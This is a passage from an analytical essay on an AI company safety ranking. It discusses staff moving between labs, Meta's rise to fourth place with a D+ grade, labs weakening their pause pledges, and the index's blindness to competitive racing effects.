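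The labs draw on overlapping groups of people. xAI had hired at least 40 former Google employees by August 2025, according to Wayt's *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*. Researchers with similar backgrounds work under very different safety practices, which suggests that leaders and company structure matter a great deal. However, the people who moved to xAI may have been the ones who cared least about safety.

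Meta is a useful check because it has never organised its AI work around preventing a catastrophe. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions after reshuffling its AI leadership and publishing a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. New leaders and laws can evidently improve a company's grades within months, even if its staff's beliefs stay the same. But Meta still earned only a D+, and it was one of four companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that had weakened their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

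A ranking of individual companies also leaves out their effect on one another. Several reviewers criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for racing towards recursive self-improvement, but none of the 37 indicators measures whether a lab makes its competitors move faster. Musk helped found OpenAI because he was worried about Google's lead in AI, and later founded xAI because he was worried about OpenAI. If Anthropic's success leads him to spend more on catching up, Anthropic's grade will not reflect the added danger.
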